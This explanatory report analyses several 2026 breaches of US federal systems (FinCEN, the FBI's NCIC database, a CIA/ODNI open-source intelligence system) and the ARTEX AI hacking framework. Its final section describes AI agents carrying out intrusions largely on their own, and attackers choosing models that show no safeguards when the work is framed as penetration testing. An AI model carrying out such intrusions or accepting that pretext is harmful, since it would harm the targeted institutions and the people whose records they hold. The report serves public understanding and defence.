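The notice caused alarm because of the records FinCEN holds. According to ThreatRoundup's *FinCEN Pulls Systems Offline After Hackers Get In* (2026), banks, casinos and money transmitters send the bureau reports of suspicious activity and large cash transactions. They file these reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. FinCEN also keeps a database of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company but may not be named in its public paperwork.

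The law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. A criminal who obtained the reports could learn which accounts banks had flagged and move the money before investigators acted. A foreign intelligence service could search them for officials with money troubles or businesses under suspicion. Someone else could use a report to blackmail an innocent customer.

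A FinCEN spokesperson said that investigators, including the FBI and CISA, believed at the time that there was no evidence of a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act database or the ownership database. The spokesperson probably replied after Greig's article first appeared, because ThreatRoundup wrote in its summary of the article that the Treasury and FinCEN had not answered his questions.

The statement is more useful than Fordyce's because it names the two databases that matter most and presents the finding as provisional. A day or so after disclosure is early for such a conclusion, and investigators could still find evidence. The statement also doesn't cover the bureau's other systems, which might hold staff emails or working files that draw on the same reports. On Thursday 26 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *FinCEN hack* that the bureau had not said what the breach exposed.

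The practical effects on banks seem to have been modest. Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, also reported that the filing portal was working and that the bureau had extended deadlines for affected filers. The extension, to 30 December, applied only to certain filings. Lojo (2026), in *FinCEN Takes Systems Offline After Cyber Incident*, advised filers on which ones qualified and how to verify that FinCEN had accepted a report. Verification matters because a bank that files during a partial outage might wrongly assume that its report arrived.

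More time to file protects banks from penalties, but it can delay information that investigators need immediately. FinCEN asked institutions to call a hotline if they needed to get a suspicious activity report to law enforcement.

Nobody had claimed responsibility by 25 November, and ThreatRoundup noted that no one had published the method of intrusion or any technical traces that other organizations could look for. News coverage still presented the FinCEN incident as one of a series. Federal News Network headlined its report *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026), and Greig pointed out that the news came on the same day as the reports about the CIA.

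Greig also noted that US officials had accused Chinese state-backed groups of breaching the Treasury in 2024 and 2025. In the first case, the hackers reached computers used by Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, and her deputy, Adewale Adeyemo. This history makes China a reasonable suspect, but it is weak evidence of who was behind the FinCEN intrusion, because ordinary criminals would also want to see what banks had reported about them. ThreatRoundup labeled the earlier breaches "Context, not attribution" and wrote that nothing so far linked the groups behind them to the FinCEN incident. Greig connected ARTEX only to the CIA breach.

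### How the two responses differed

The Agriculture Department's own security center detected the intrusion into its systems. FinCEN has not said who detected the one in its systems. Its staff may have noticed the intrusion, or the FBI, CISA or a software supplier may have warned them. Neither agency has said how long the hackers had been inside, which matters for judging the assurances about data because hackers could have copied far more in two months than in an afternoon.

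To contain the damage, the Agriculture Department changed every database password at once, which disrupted programs across its farm agencies for most of a week. FinCEN shut down some systems but kept its main public service, the filing website, running. The intruder at FinCEN may have got less far, or the bureau may have separated its systems better to begin with. Leaving the website up was a sound choice only if the intruder had no access to it, and the public has to rely on the investigators' account of that.

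FinCEN also did more than the Agriculture Department for the people who depended on it, announcing the breach on the website they already used and moving their deadlines. Farmers learned of the department's breach from a leaked email. On Thursday Beam acknowledged the outages and told DTN that technicians were working on them. Fordyce confirmed the cause at a press event on Friday, but by that evening the department's press office had not issued a public statement. Marquardt said his union knew "only what's been shared publicly".

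It is less clear that FinCEN was quicker to disclose its breach. The Agriculture Department publicly confirmed its breach four days after an internal email, and outsiders know the length of that delay only because someone leaked the email. No comparable document has emerged from FinCEN, so the bureau could have known about the intruder for an hour or several weeks before it posted its notice. The Verge was the first to report the incident, so FinCEN may have posted the notice because reporters were already asking.

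## The breach of the FBI's national crime database

On the night of Friday 20 November, CNN reported that the FBI was investigating a breach of the National Crime Information Center (NCIC). Xinhua's *FBI investigating cyberattack on crime database* (2026) noted that NBC News had described the hackers' entry into the farmer payment system hours earlier. The FBI has since said almost nothing about the breach. The public doesn't know whether the hackers read, copied or changed the records, and each would cause different problems for the police who rely on the database.

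### What NCIC holds and how a check works

The FBI opened NCIC in 1967 with fewer than 400,000 records. By the end of the 2015 fiscal year, according to the bureau's public history of the system, it held about 12 million active records and handled an average of 12.6 million transactions a day, including searches, new entries and updates. These figures are old, but they give an idea of the scale.

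*Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, describes the database's contents using an FBI overview from July 2022. Besides fugitives and stolen vehicles, the database covers people under protection orders, foreign fugitives and people who appear to have violated immigration laws. Cynthia Kaiser, a former top official in the FBI's cyber division, told Sabin that it also covers suspected terrorists and missing people, including children. She said NCIC had kept its information secure for nearly 60 years.

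Most of the records are short. A warrant record lists the person, the offense and the police force seeking the arrest, and it may include a warning that the person is dangerous. The court and the police who obtained the warrant keep the warrant itself and the evidence for it.

Suppose a state trooper in Ohio stops a car for speeding. The trooper types the driver's license number into a laptop or reads it to a dispatcher. The query passes through the state's police network to the FBI's computers, which return an answer within seconds. If nothing matches, the trooper writes a ticket and the driver leaves.

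If the search turns up a warrant from Kentucky, the trooper has a "hit". According to the FBI overview, an NCIC record does not by itself establish probable cause, the grounds for suspicion that American law requires before an arrest, so the trooper has to contact the Kentucky agency that entered the record. Staff there find the warrant and check that it is still in force and describes this driver. NCIC's rules give them ten minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour for a routine one.

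### What is known about the attack

CNN cited two people briefed on the matter. NBC News also reported the investigation on Friday night, according to Berkowitz's *Trump says FBI hack might expose Russia "hoax"* (2026). The next day the Associated Press confirmed the story with one unnamed source. *FBI's national crime database targeted in hack, Trump says* (ABC News, 2026) cites an unnamed law enforcement source who said hackers had got into the database. Even if some of these sources were the same people, several newsrooms did their own reporting, so the breach itself is fairly well established.

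The sources confirmed little beyond the breach. The law enforcement source told ABC News that it was unclear who the hackers were or how far they had got. The Associated Press saw no immediate sign of a connection to that month's outages. The scope was still unclear on Monday, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) Nextgov/FCW article, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*. Constantin reported that nearly two weeks later The New York Times connected the breach to China-linked hackers using ARTEX, but said the significance of the recent breaches was unclear. Sabin pointed out that a breach of NCIC doesn't necessarily mean that hackers reached or stole the whole database.

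The date of the attack, Thursday 19 November, is uncertain. Greig credited it partly to the Associated Press, but the AP story that ABC News ran on Saturday doesn't date the attack. NJTODAY.NEWS's *FBI investigating breach of its National Crime Information Center database* (2026), a small local site's article that retold much of CNN's account, says that FBI officials had learned of the incident by the time Patel appeared on Fox News on Thursday. Thursday may therefore be when the FBI noticed the hackers, who could have broken in earlier.

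Nobody has said publicly how the intruders got in. Jason Pack, a retired FBI supervisory special agent, suggested looking at the system's connections to other agencies. He told ABC News that although the bureau runs NCIC, police forces nationwide have links to it. Pack was not part of the investigation and did not claim to know how the intruders entered.

His suggestion matters because the route would affect how much damage the hackers could do. Someone who stole one police employee's login could search for people a few at a time, but could change only the records of that employee's agency, because NCIC does not let one agency alter another's entries. Someone who controlled the FBI's central servers might be able to copy the records in bulk and rewrite any of them. A reporter could fairly call either intrusion a hack of NCIC.

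### Stolen records and altered ones

If police in Kentucky want the driver for armed robbery and hackers have only copied his record, the trooper in Ohio still gets a hit because the original is still in the database.

A fugitive who finds his name in the stolen records may leave the country or stop using that name. A foreign intelligence service could check whether American police are looking for any of its people. Someone could embarrass or blackmail a person whose record mentions an old arrest or a protection order. The FBI can't prevent any of this by restoring the database, because the thieves already have copies.

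If hackers have changed the database, the trooper may make a wrong decision at the roadside. The confirmation call to the other agency would reveal only some of the changes.

| Change to the database | What the trooper sees | Would the confirmation call catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers delete the driver's warrant record | No match | No, because the trooper has no reason to call anyone |
| Hackers alter his name, date of birth and license number | Probably no match | No, for the same reason |
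| Hackers remove a warning that he is armed | A match with no warning | Only if staff in Kentucky mention the danger |
| Hackers add a false warrant for an innocent driver | A match | Yes, because Kentucky has no such warrant, but the driver has to wait |
| Hackers report an innocent driver's car as stolen | A match on the license plate | Yes, but police may already have drawn their guns |

The confirmation rule protects people from wrongful arrest and applies only when a search returns a record, so it doesn't help when a record has disappeared. The same gap would affect gun sales, because the FBI searches NCIC when someone tries to buy a gun from a licensed dealer. A deleted protection order could help an abusive partner pass that check.

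Even when the call exposes a bad record, it can come too late. In *Herring v. United States*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, an Alabama officer arrested a man on a warrant listed in a neighboring county's computer. A clerk there looked for the paper copy, found that the court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, and reported the error within about fifteen minutes. By then the officer had searched the man and found drugs and a gun. The case involved a clerical error in a county system, not a hack of NCIC, but a planted record could lead to the same kind of arrest.

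Agencies must also periodically confirm that each of their NCIC records is still accurate, which should eventually expose a false entry. This is less likely to expose a deletion if staff work from a list of the records in the database, because the deleted record won't be on it. To find it, they would have to look up each warrant in their own files.

The FBI could also compare the database with a backup from before the hackers first got in, but investigators would need to know when that was. If Thursday was only the day the breach was discovered, a backup from Wednesday might already contain the hackers' changes.

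No tampering had come to light by early December. A former FBI official who led investigations into cybercriminal groups told CNN that the integrity of the database was vital to daily policing, according to NJTODAY.NEWS, and Pack said that accurate answers can decide whether an officer gets home at the end of a shift. Both were describing potential harm. Large-scale tampering would probably have become obvious quickly, because police run so many searches each day. A few altered records could go unnoticed for months, and the FBI has not publicly ruled that out. But hackers who wanted to keep reading the database would have had good reason not to alter it, because any change could expose them.

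### Trump's comments about the Russia investigation

President Trump was the first named official to acknowledge the breach. Kayleigh McEnany, his former press secretary, interviewed him by phone on Fox News on Saturday 21 November. "We just heard about it," he said, and called it "not good".

Trump's remarks are weaker confirmation than some headlines suggested. CNN's report was less than a day old when he spoke, and he could have been reacting to the news as much as to a briefing. Greig wrote that the president had been briefed, but the remarks that he and other reporters quoted don't establish that. If Trump first heard of the breach on Saturday, the FBI had already known about it for about two days.

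Trump then put what he called "a positive spin" on the breach. "Maybe we'll learn things that we would have never learned otherwise," he said, and brought up the "Russia Russia Russia hoax", his name for the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. According to Berkowitz, he also mentioned voter fraud and Ukraine, the subject of the phone call that led to his first impeachment. Greig understood Trump to mean that investigative files about him might become public.

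ABC News reported that NCIC would not hold information about the Russia and Ukraine investigations, and the description of its contents supports this. The FBI keeps interview notes, intercepted messages and agents' reports in its case files, which are in a separate system.

At most, NCIC might hold a brief record about someone charged as a result of those investigations. In 2018, for example, a federal grand jury indicted twelve Russian intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, and the database could plausibly list them as fugitives. Such a record would reveal little, because the indictment has been public for years.

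Trump's hope also depended on someone publishing the data. Thieves often keep what they steal or sell it privately, and a foreign intelligence service usually prefers that its target not know what was taken. The hackers could in principle have moved from NCIC into the FBI's case files, but no source has reported that, and Trump offered no evidence for it.

### What Patel would not say

At a Justice Department press conference on Tuesday 24 November about the government's campaign against scammers, a reporter asked FBI Director Kash Patel who was behind the breach and what they had obtained. Patel replied that "the matter is ongoing" and gave no details, according to Starks (2026), in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*. He said the FBI was working with other agencies and promised to make the information public through the Justice Department or Congress.

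Patel's answer is the best on-the-record evidence that the investigation exists, since he runs the agency conducting it. He had an ordinary reason to withhold other details, since they could help the hackers.

Patel's claim that the FBI had "publicly released" what it was permitted to is harder to believe. The bureau had declined to comment to the Associated Press and ABC News over the weekend and had not responded to Axios. None of the coverage quotes an FBI notice about NCIC, whereas FinCEN posted a notice about its own breach the same evening. Police departments may have received private warnings, but people with records in the database had to rely on the press.

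Patel also said that intrusions were "down 36% based on FBI caseload" under Trump compared with President Biden. That figure can't by itself show that Americans are suffering fewer intrusions, because caseload can also fall if victims report less or the bureau has fewer people to open cases. Sabin noted that the FBI had lost a significant number of staff since Trump returned to office, and that NPR had estimated in October that its field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their counterintelligence posts. Counterintelligence agents work on foreign spying, not on cybercrime in general, so those vacancies explain only part of any drop.

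Patel's Fox News appearance the previous Thursday was already awkwardly timed because of the FBI's own breach. He used it to promote Operation Winter Shield, a campaign urging organizations to patch their systems. NJTODAY.NEWS wrote that he spoke of the campaign as if it were still running, although the FBI had finished it months before.

### The September breach of the FBI's jobs site

The FBI was still dealing with an earlier break-in. In September, a criminal group called ShinyHunters had attacked the bureau's job application website. The hackers defaced the site and said they had stolen sensitive information about agents and applicants, according to Starks. The FBI said at the time that it was investigating.

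Accounts differ on how much was stolen, and all of them rely at least partly on the thieves' claims. Sabin reported that the group claimed to have taken 2 terabytes of data, including personal information about thousands of employees and applicants. Greig wrote that the group had allegedly stolen information on every FBI employee. Criminals have a motive to exaggerate, because a bigger haul brings a higher price and more attention. The volume of data is a poor measure of harm, since a few large video files can take up more space than the personal details of an entire workforce.

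ShinyHunters never leaked the data. Former officials warned in September that the group could sell it to other hackers or use it to target agents, including those working undercover. That danger lasts because an agent's name and date of birth stay the same. According to NJTODAY.NEWS, some employees complained about how the bureau had notified and supported them.

Within two months, police had arrested several people in the case, including a cybersecurity expert from Canada, according to Greig. NJTODAY.NEWS reported criminal charges against a Canadian cybersecurity researcher and author, presumably the same person. No court has tested the charges yet, but they show that investigators thought they could connect particular people to the case.

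| | Jobs site, September | NCIC, November |
|---|---|---|
| Main people affected | FBI employees and job applicants | People with records in the database; police who rely on them |
| How the public learned | The hackers defaced the site and announced a theft | Unnamed sources told CNN |
| Data the hackers took | 2 terabytes, by their own account | Not public |
| Who did it | ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Not public in November |
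| Arrests | Several | None reported |

ShinyHunters advertised its September attack, as groups that live by extortion and selling data normally do. The November coverage of NCIC mentioned no defaced page, ransom demand or boast. That silence fits spying better than extortion, but it is weak evidence, because criminals sometimes negotiate in private before they go public. Criminals would also find buyers for a list of people wanted by the police. The September attack is a good reason not to assume that a foreign government is behind every intrusion at the FBI, but it is not evidence that ShinyHunters came back in November.

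The sensitivity of the records in NCIC isn't evidence that a government was behind the breach either, because criminals had reached other law enforcement records that year. In August a ransomware attack, in which hackers typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, hit the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The agency said the affected system contained information about targets of its investigations, Greig noted.

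Several outlets called the NCIC breach the FBI's second in recent months, which is right if the count starts in September. Greig wrote that it would be the second incident of the year, but this seems too low, since the Associated Press noted that the FBI had disclosed in March that it was investigating "suspicious activities" on an internal system with sensitive information about surveillance and investigations. Raw Story's *Kash Patel dealt humiliating blow as ‘major’ hack threatens to spread* (2026) described a memo in which Francey Hakes, who leads the Justice Department's Executive Office for U.S. Attorneys, warned that hackers had likely used the agency's servers to reach the data of employees across the department. The article appeared on 3 November, more than two weeks before CNN's report on NCIC, so the memo most likely concerned an earlier intrusion.

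## The breach of the intelligence system used by the CIA

On Tuesday 24 November, the day Kash Patel declined to say who had broken into NCIC, The New York Times reported that hackers had also broken into a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyze open-source intelligence. The people who described the breach to reporters said it had not exposed classified information. The breach could still be a concern, because such a system can hold a record of what analysts have been looking for as well as the public material they searched.

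### What the system does

The system searches public and commercial material for anything useful to intelligence analysts. Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, included private data brokers among the sources of this material. These companies collect and sell records about people and businesses.

Suppose an analyst wants to know when a foreign navy will launch a new ship. She might order a satellite picture of the shipyard every morning, save a search for nearby residents' social media posts, and buy records of deliveries to the yard. None of this is secret, but together it may reveal the launch date. The New York Times's report, as The Straits Times ran it, noted that purchased data can be "highly revealing", especially in combination. Analysts can also compare purchased data with intercepted messages or reports from human sources.

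The CIA and ODNI both used the system. The breach also affected the NGA, which would have a use for the system's satellite pictures. Sharing a system saves agencies from buying the same data several times, but it also means that one break-in can affect all of them. It is unclear which agency ran the system. Cooper called it a CIA system, whereas The New York Times said only that the breach had affected several agencies.

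### Why it has to be online

Agencies can keep a classified network off the public internet, but a program that gathers news and social media posts has to connect to the websites that publish them. It also has to open files from strangers, and a malicious file can exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. Data vendors need a way to deliver what they sell. Hackers could get in through any of these connections.

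Ben Bernstein, who manages cybersecurity advisers at the security firm Huntress, told Starks that open-source networks are hard to protect because they need a connection to the public internet. That is certainly true of the machines that collect the material, but less obviously true of those where analysts search it and keep their notes. An agency could copy the collected material over a one-way link to a closed network, so that an intruder on the collecting machines would see the incoming articles but few of the analysts' questions. However, analysts on the closed network couldn't click through from an article to a live website. It is not publicly known whether the agencies had separated the two groups of machines.

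### The reports of 24 November

The New York Times reported the breach first. The Associated Press published Cooper's story by 4:30 p.m. in Washington, and CyberScoop and Nextgov/FCW had each found their own sources before 6 p.m. Nextgov/FCW's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited one person who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was over. *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (Bureau of AI, 2026), a summary of that report on an AI governance website, added that the breach had reportedly affected the NGA at the same time.

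*CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), an Inquisitr article produced with AI tools from other outlets' reporting, relays two further accounts. One is a short statement from an unnamed CIA official to the Washington Examiner. The other is from CNN, which did not know when the hack had happened or whether it was over.

| Outlet | Unnamed sources | How they described it | Agencies named | Resolved? | Source |
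|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | US officials and others familiar with the matter | A breach that exposed some unclassified information | CIA, ODNI, NGA | Yes, according to one person | The Straits Times |
| Associated Press | One person | A breach in a cyberattack | CIA | Yes | Cooper |
| CyberScoop | One person | A "disruption" with limited exposure, and a "hack" | CIA, ODNI | Not stated | Starks |
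| Nextgov/FCW | Two people | A breach, according to one; a disruption, according to the other | CIA, ODNI, NGA | Yes, according to one person | DiMolfetta; Bureau of AI |
| Washington Examiner | One CIA official | A "disruption" | None | Yes | Inquisitr |
| CNN | Number not given | A hack | CIA | Not known | Inquisitr |

The breach is well established, since four newsrooms cited sources who described it. The assurances about its effects may come from fewer sources than the table suggests. The CIA official told the Washington Examiner that there had been a disruption, that it had not affected classified systems and that it was resolved. Nextgov/FCW's second source made the same three points, and the Associated Press's source made the last two. CyberScoop's source spoke of "our classified networks", which suggests that the source worked for one of the agencies. Several reporters may have heard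 from the same official, or from different officials using the same prepared lines. In that case, the assurances would be reliable evidence of what the CIA wanted to say, but not several independent checks on whether it was true.

#### "Disruption" and "breach"

A disruption can happen without an intruder, and the CIA official's statement did not mention hackers. Read alone, the statement could describe a failed software update like the one that apparently brought down NSANet the week before.

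CyberScoop's source acknowledged a "hack" and also said that there had been a disruption. Hackers may have caused the disruption by damaging the system, or defenders may have taken it offline after finding them, as technicians did at the Agriculture Department and FinCEN. Nobody has said which happened. Describing the incident only as a disruption leaves out the possible theft of data, which matters most to a spy agency because hackers keep anything they copied even after service returns to normal.

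The New York Times was more direct, reporting that the breach had exposed some of the agencies' unclassified information. "Exposed" could still mean either that hackers copied files or only that they had enough access to do so.

#### The other agencies

The New York Times changed its account of the other victims during the day. An early version, quoted by the technology site Slashdot, named only the CIA and ODNI, and cited two people who believed the breach had also exposed information at "other government agencies". Newsweek's *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) repeated that wording. The later version, in The Straits Times, dropped the phrase and named the NGA instead. It also referred to the CIA and "at least two other" spy agencies, so there may be more victims, but it no longer implied that the breach had spread to agencies outside intelligence.

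No report explains how the breach affected the NGA. Its analysts may have had accounts on the shared system, in which case hackers could have seen their searches. The agency may instead have supplied data to the system, or run a connected copy of its own. A breach of such a copy would be more serious, because hackers who got into an NGA server might have been able to move on to others.

According to Inquisitr, two Pentagon officials told Fox News that hackers had not breached the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The NGA is part of that department, so the denial slightly favors the idea that NGA staff were using a shared system run by another agency.

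*US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Nextgov/FCW also reported a recent intrusion into the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, which protects military networks. That report is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon officials' denial. The officials may have meant only that the breach of the intelligence system did not affect the department. Otherwise, either they or Nextgov/FCW's sources were wrong.

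#### The possible date

The agencies have not said when the breach occurred. Fox News reported, citing multiple sources, that the CIA, ODNI and the FBI were all breached on the same day the previous week, but *CIA Spooks Hit by Mystery Hack in New Cyber Breach* (Tomazin, 2026) attributed the claim about the timing to a single FBI source. If that claim and the reported date of the NCIC attack are both correct, hackers broke into the intelligence system on Thursday 19 November.

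The CIA and ODNI would naturally share a date because they shared a system, but a match with the FBI could mean that one group was working through a list of targets. Alternatively, the FBI might have found the hackers in its own database and warned other agencies what to look for, so that all three noticed their intruders on the same day, regardless of how long the intruders had been there.

Some of CNN's sources thought that the CIA and FBI incidents were unconnected. By 4 December, officials suspected China-linked hackers using ARTEX in both.

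If the breach happened on Thursday, it was three days old when Clayton appeared on the Sunday news programs to calm the public about the outages. Asked about the FBI's database, he said the bureau was dealing with its incident "in the ordinary course". In the remarks The New York Times quoted, he didn't mention a breach at his own office. His staff may not have discovered it yet.

### What the agencies said

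None of the three agencies has issued a statement about the breach from a named official. The CIA declined to comment to The New York Times, CyberScoop and CNN, while an unnamed CIA official gave the Washington Examiner a three-part account. Officials often speak anonymously to get a message into the press without committing their agency to it. The FBI referred Newsweek's question about the breach to the CIA, which didn't immediately reply.

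An unnamed ODNI official said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems". This is compatible with the CIA official's admission of a disruption if ODNI didn't regard the open-source system as critical. The statement doesn't cover whether anyone stole ODNI's data. The NGA didn't respond to The New York Times.

CyberScoop's source gave the fullest reassurance, saying that the exposure was limited and that "no other systems are currently at risk". "Limited" has no agreed meaning. An exposure of a few hundred files could be called limited in a system that stores millions, even if those files listed every subject the CIA was following. To be confident that no other systems were at risk, investigators would need to know how the hackers got in and where they went afterwards. The word "currently" also leaves open whether other systems may have been at risk earlier.

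The confirmation of the breach came from the unnamed source, although a summary attached to CyberScoop's article says the CIA and ODNI "confirmed" it. The article itself reports that the CIA declined to comment and that ODNI had not responded.

### What an intruder could learn

Most of the raw material would have little value to a foreign intelligence service, which can read the same news and buy many of the same satellite pictures. Bernstein argued that the value lies in seeing what the CIA and ODNI do with it. He said that someone who could see the analysts' searches would get a good view of American intelligence priorities and "blind spots".

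If a naval officer in that country could read the saved searches of the analyst watching the shipyard, he would learn that the Americans knew about the project and roughly how closely they were following it. If his navy was building a second ship at another yard, and no American analyst had ever searched for that yard, he could reasonably hope that the ship was still a secret. He could also stop local workers from posting pictures, or have some of them post misleading ones on the accounts the analyst was following.

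Searches may even reveal classified information that was never on the system. Suppose a human source tells the CIA about a factory that no foreigner has heard of, and an analyst orders a commercial satellite picture of the site the next morning. The order is unclassified, but an intruder who saw it would know that someone had told the Americans where to look, and the factory's managers could start looking for the source. The officials' statement that classified material was not in jeopardy would still be literally true.

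Agencies can reduce this danger by mixing real searches with decoys, or by collecting so widely that no single request stands out. Much of what analysts look for is also predictable, because American intelligence chiefs tell Congress every year which countries worry them most. China and Iran would learn very little from a log showing great interest in them. The damage would come from details such as an address, a person's name, or the date a topic first appeared.

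Bernstein's argument is about what hackers could learn if they saw the searches, but nobody has reported that they did. It is also not public whether the system stored past searches alongside its articles and images, although software of this kind commonly keeps them so that analysts can repeat a search or receive alerts.

#### Two precedents

The CIA has at times kept secret how it handles public information. *Charter of Open Source Org is Classified, CIA Says*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, a research group, asked for the founding documents of Open Source Works, a CIA unit that analyzed only unclassified material. The agency replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" having such records. The federation found this odd, and the refusal may owe as much to habit as to any real danger. Still, it suggests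 that a breach is not necessarily minor just because the underlying material is public.

An earlier breach at the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites, is a better guide to the possible harm. Hackers got into its Acquisition Research Center, an unclassified website that agencies use to manage sensitive contracts. SC Media's *US intelligence site breached* relayed claims from people close to the matter that the breach affected companies' intellectual property, personal details, and information about a CIA technology program called Digital Hammer.

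The Washington Times (2025) described Digital Hammer as a closely guarded program to develop open-source intelligence platforms, miniature sensors and hidden surveillance tools. The program focuses on the threat from Chinese intelligence. Parts of many of its projects are unclassified, and a foreign spy who read those parts could learn what the CIA was trying to build and perhaps which companies were helping.

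The earlier breach shows that an unclassified website can reveal a good deal about a secret program. But the hackers would have found different things in the two systems, because companies used the contracting site to offer new technology to the government, while analysts used the system breached in November to search for information. No source has connected the two breaches.

### What has not been made public

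ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted on 25 November that nobody had published the point of entry or any technical traces of the intruders. The likely damage depends a lot on how they got in. Hackers who stole one analyst's password might have seen only that person's work, while a flaw in the software running the whole system could have given them everyone's. If they came in through a data vendor, its other customers may need to check their own networks.

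How long the hackers had access is also unknown. An afternoon would be long enough to copy a list of topics. Over several months, they could have watched the list change as crises came and went, and learned how quickly the Americans noticed each one. The statements that the issue is "resolved" presumably mean that the hackers are out and the system is running again, but they don't indicate when the hackers got in.

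The agencies also have not said what the hackers took. They may have taken public news articles, purchased data that the vendor's contract forbids the agencies to share, or the analysts' searches and notes. A list of user accounts could be more sensitive than any of these, because it might name CIA employees who work under cover. The CIA again declined to comment when The New York Times returned to the subject on 4 December, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

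The published statements also do not address whether the hackers changed or added anything. Analysts are used to false stories on the open internet and can judge a post by who wrote it and when. They would find it harder to notice that someone had changed the date on a genuine satellite image after it reached the system. The agencies could check for tampering by comparing their stored copies with the vendors' originals, if the vendors kept them.

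## ARTEX, the AI hacking tool named by officials

By 4 December, US officials suspected that hackers had used ARTEX in three of the four federal breaches. ARTEX is a program that gives AI models a goal and a set of hacking tools and coordinates their work. Its developer released it in July 2026 as a tool for testing systems with their owners' permission. Within weeks, criminals were using it against banks, and in October two security companies reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government were using it too.

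### How ARTEX works

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Much like intruders, the testers find out which of the target's machines are online, look for flaws and weak passwords, get into one machine, and use what they find there to reach others. Programs for each of these jobs existed long before ARTEX, but a person had to choose which one to run, read the results and decide what to try next.

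ARTEX passes most of those decisions to AI models. According to the FBI, the operator describes a goal in ordinary language and ARTEX turns it into commands for a team of AI agents. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) described "planner" agents, which work out what to do, and "worker" agents, which do it. Suppose a tester asks whether an outsider could reach a company's customer records. A planner might have one worker list the company's websites while another looks for forgotten login pages. If a worker finds a login page with a weak password, the planner can have more workers use it to get further in and drop the other leads.

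The framework has no AI model of its own and connects to outside models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and several Chinese ones. The FBI wrote that attackers mostly use Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are capable and fairly cheap and show no obvious safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. ARTEX is hard to shut down because an operator who loses access to one company's model can switch to another's. Connecting a newer model can also make an old copy of ARTEX more capable.

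### What the operator still does

Accounts differ on how much the operator has to do. The FBI wrote that ARTEX needs little human involvement once it has a goal. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which warns organizations about security flaws, attributed a September attack on its network to an AI agent acting autonomously. The attacker took 12 minutes to get from initial access to full control of a system, according to the institute's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The attack generated more than 450,000 requests.

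The security company CrowdStrike described a more active operator, who directed the agents and stepped in at decision points. In an intrusion at a Greek government body, the operator gave an agent a 2022 file containing authentication keys that the victim had probably never replaced. The agent used these keys, which scanning the network might never have turned up, to get into mailboxes.

Both accounts could be accurate. An operator who will take whatever the agents find can leave them alone, while a spy looking for particular diplomats' emails has good reason to supervise them. In either case, a person chooses the targets and the model, and can supply passwords stolen elsewhere. The agents map the target, try one approach after another, and follow up on whatever works.

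### Speed at the cost of stealth

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that hackers typing their own commands had typically managed up to 40 an hour over the past 15 years. With ARTEX, the rate could exceed 1,500. Many of these commands fail, so the higher rate doesn't mean 37 times as many successful break-ins, but failed attempts take an automated attacker very little effort.

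The agents can also search systems that a human team might not have time to check. The FBI wrote that ARTEX is good at finding weaknesses in peripheral systems, such as supplier portals and old services, which get less attention from security staff than main applications do.

All this activity is easy to notice. A careful human intruder might wait days between steps so that each login looks ordinary. ARTEX does nothing to hide by default, and its clearest sign is a burst of varied requests faster than any person could make, according to a Microsoft report summarized by Greig (2026) in *Microsoft*. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, found words such as "pentest" and "recon" in the names that some agents had given to accounts and files.

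According to Constantin, Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, a US company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that ARTEX users can move very fast but are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. By depth he may have meant taking the time to understand one network well enough to stay in it. Stealth matters less if the attack is over before anyone responds. For example, an alarm at 2 a.m. is little help if the intruder needs only three hours and no analyst reads it until 9 a.m.

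The FBI therefore wants organizations to contain such attacks automatically, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The bureau has also listed 102 internet addresses for defenders to look for. The list may help them find past intrusions, but blocking those addresses will stop few new ones. McCarthy and Ramati saw a single attack use more than 220 addresses, with almost every request coming from a different one.

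Microsoft found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. Constantin wrote that it typically attacks known flaws the target has not patched, so prompt patching should still help. Patching wouldn't always be enough, though. The Dutch institute reported that its attacker had used two previously unknown flaws.

### Release, withdrawal and copies

The developer, using the name Autumn-27, published the ARTEX code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, on 26 July. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The same account had already published a popular program for finding an organization's internet-facing machines and scanning them for flaws. ARTEX added AI agents to that kind of scanning.

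On 8 October, a day after CrowdStrike published a report on attacks in South Korea, the developer denied any part in the attacks and described ARTEX as a tool for learning, research and authorized testing. The developer also announced that the project would become closed source and receive no more updates. The original GitHub page disappeared at about the same time.

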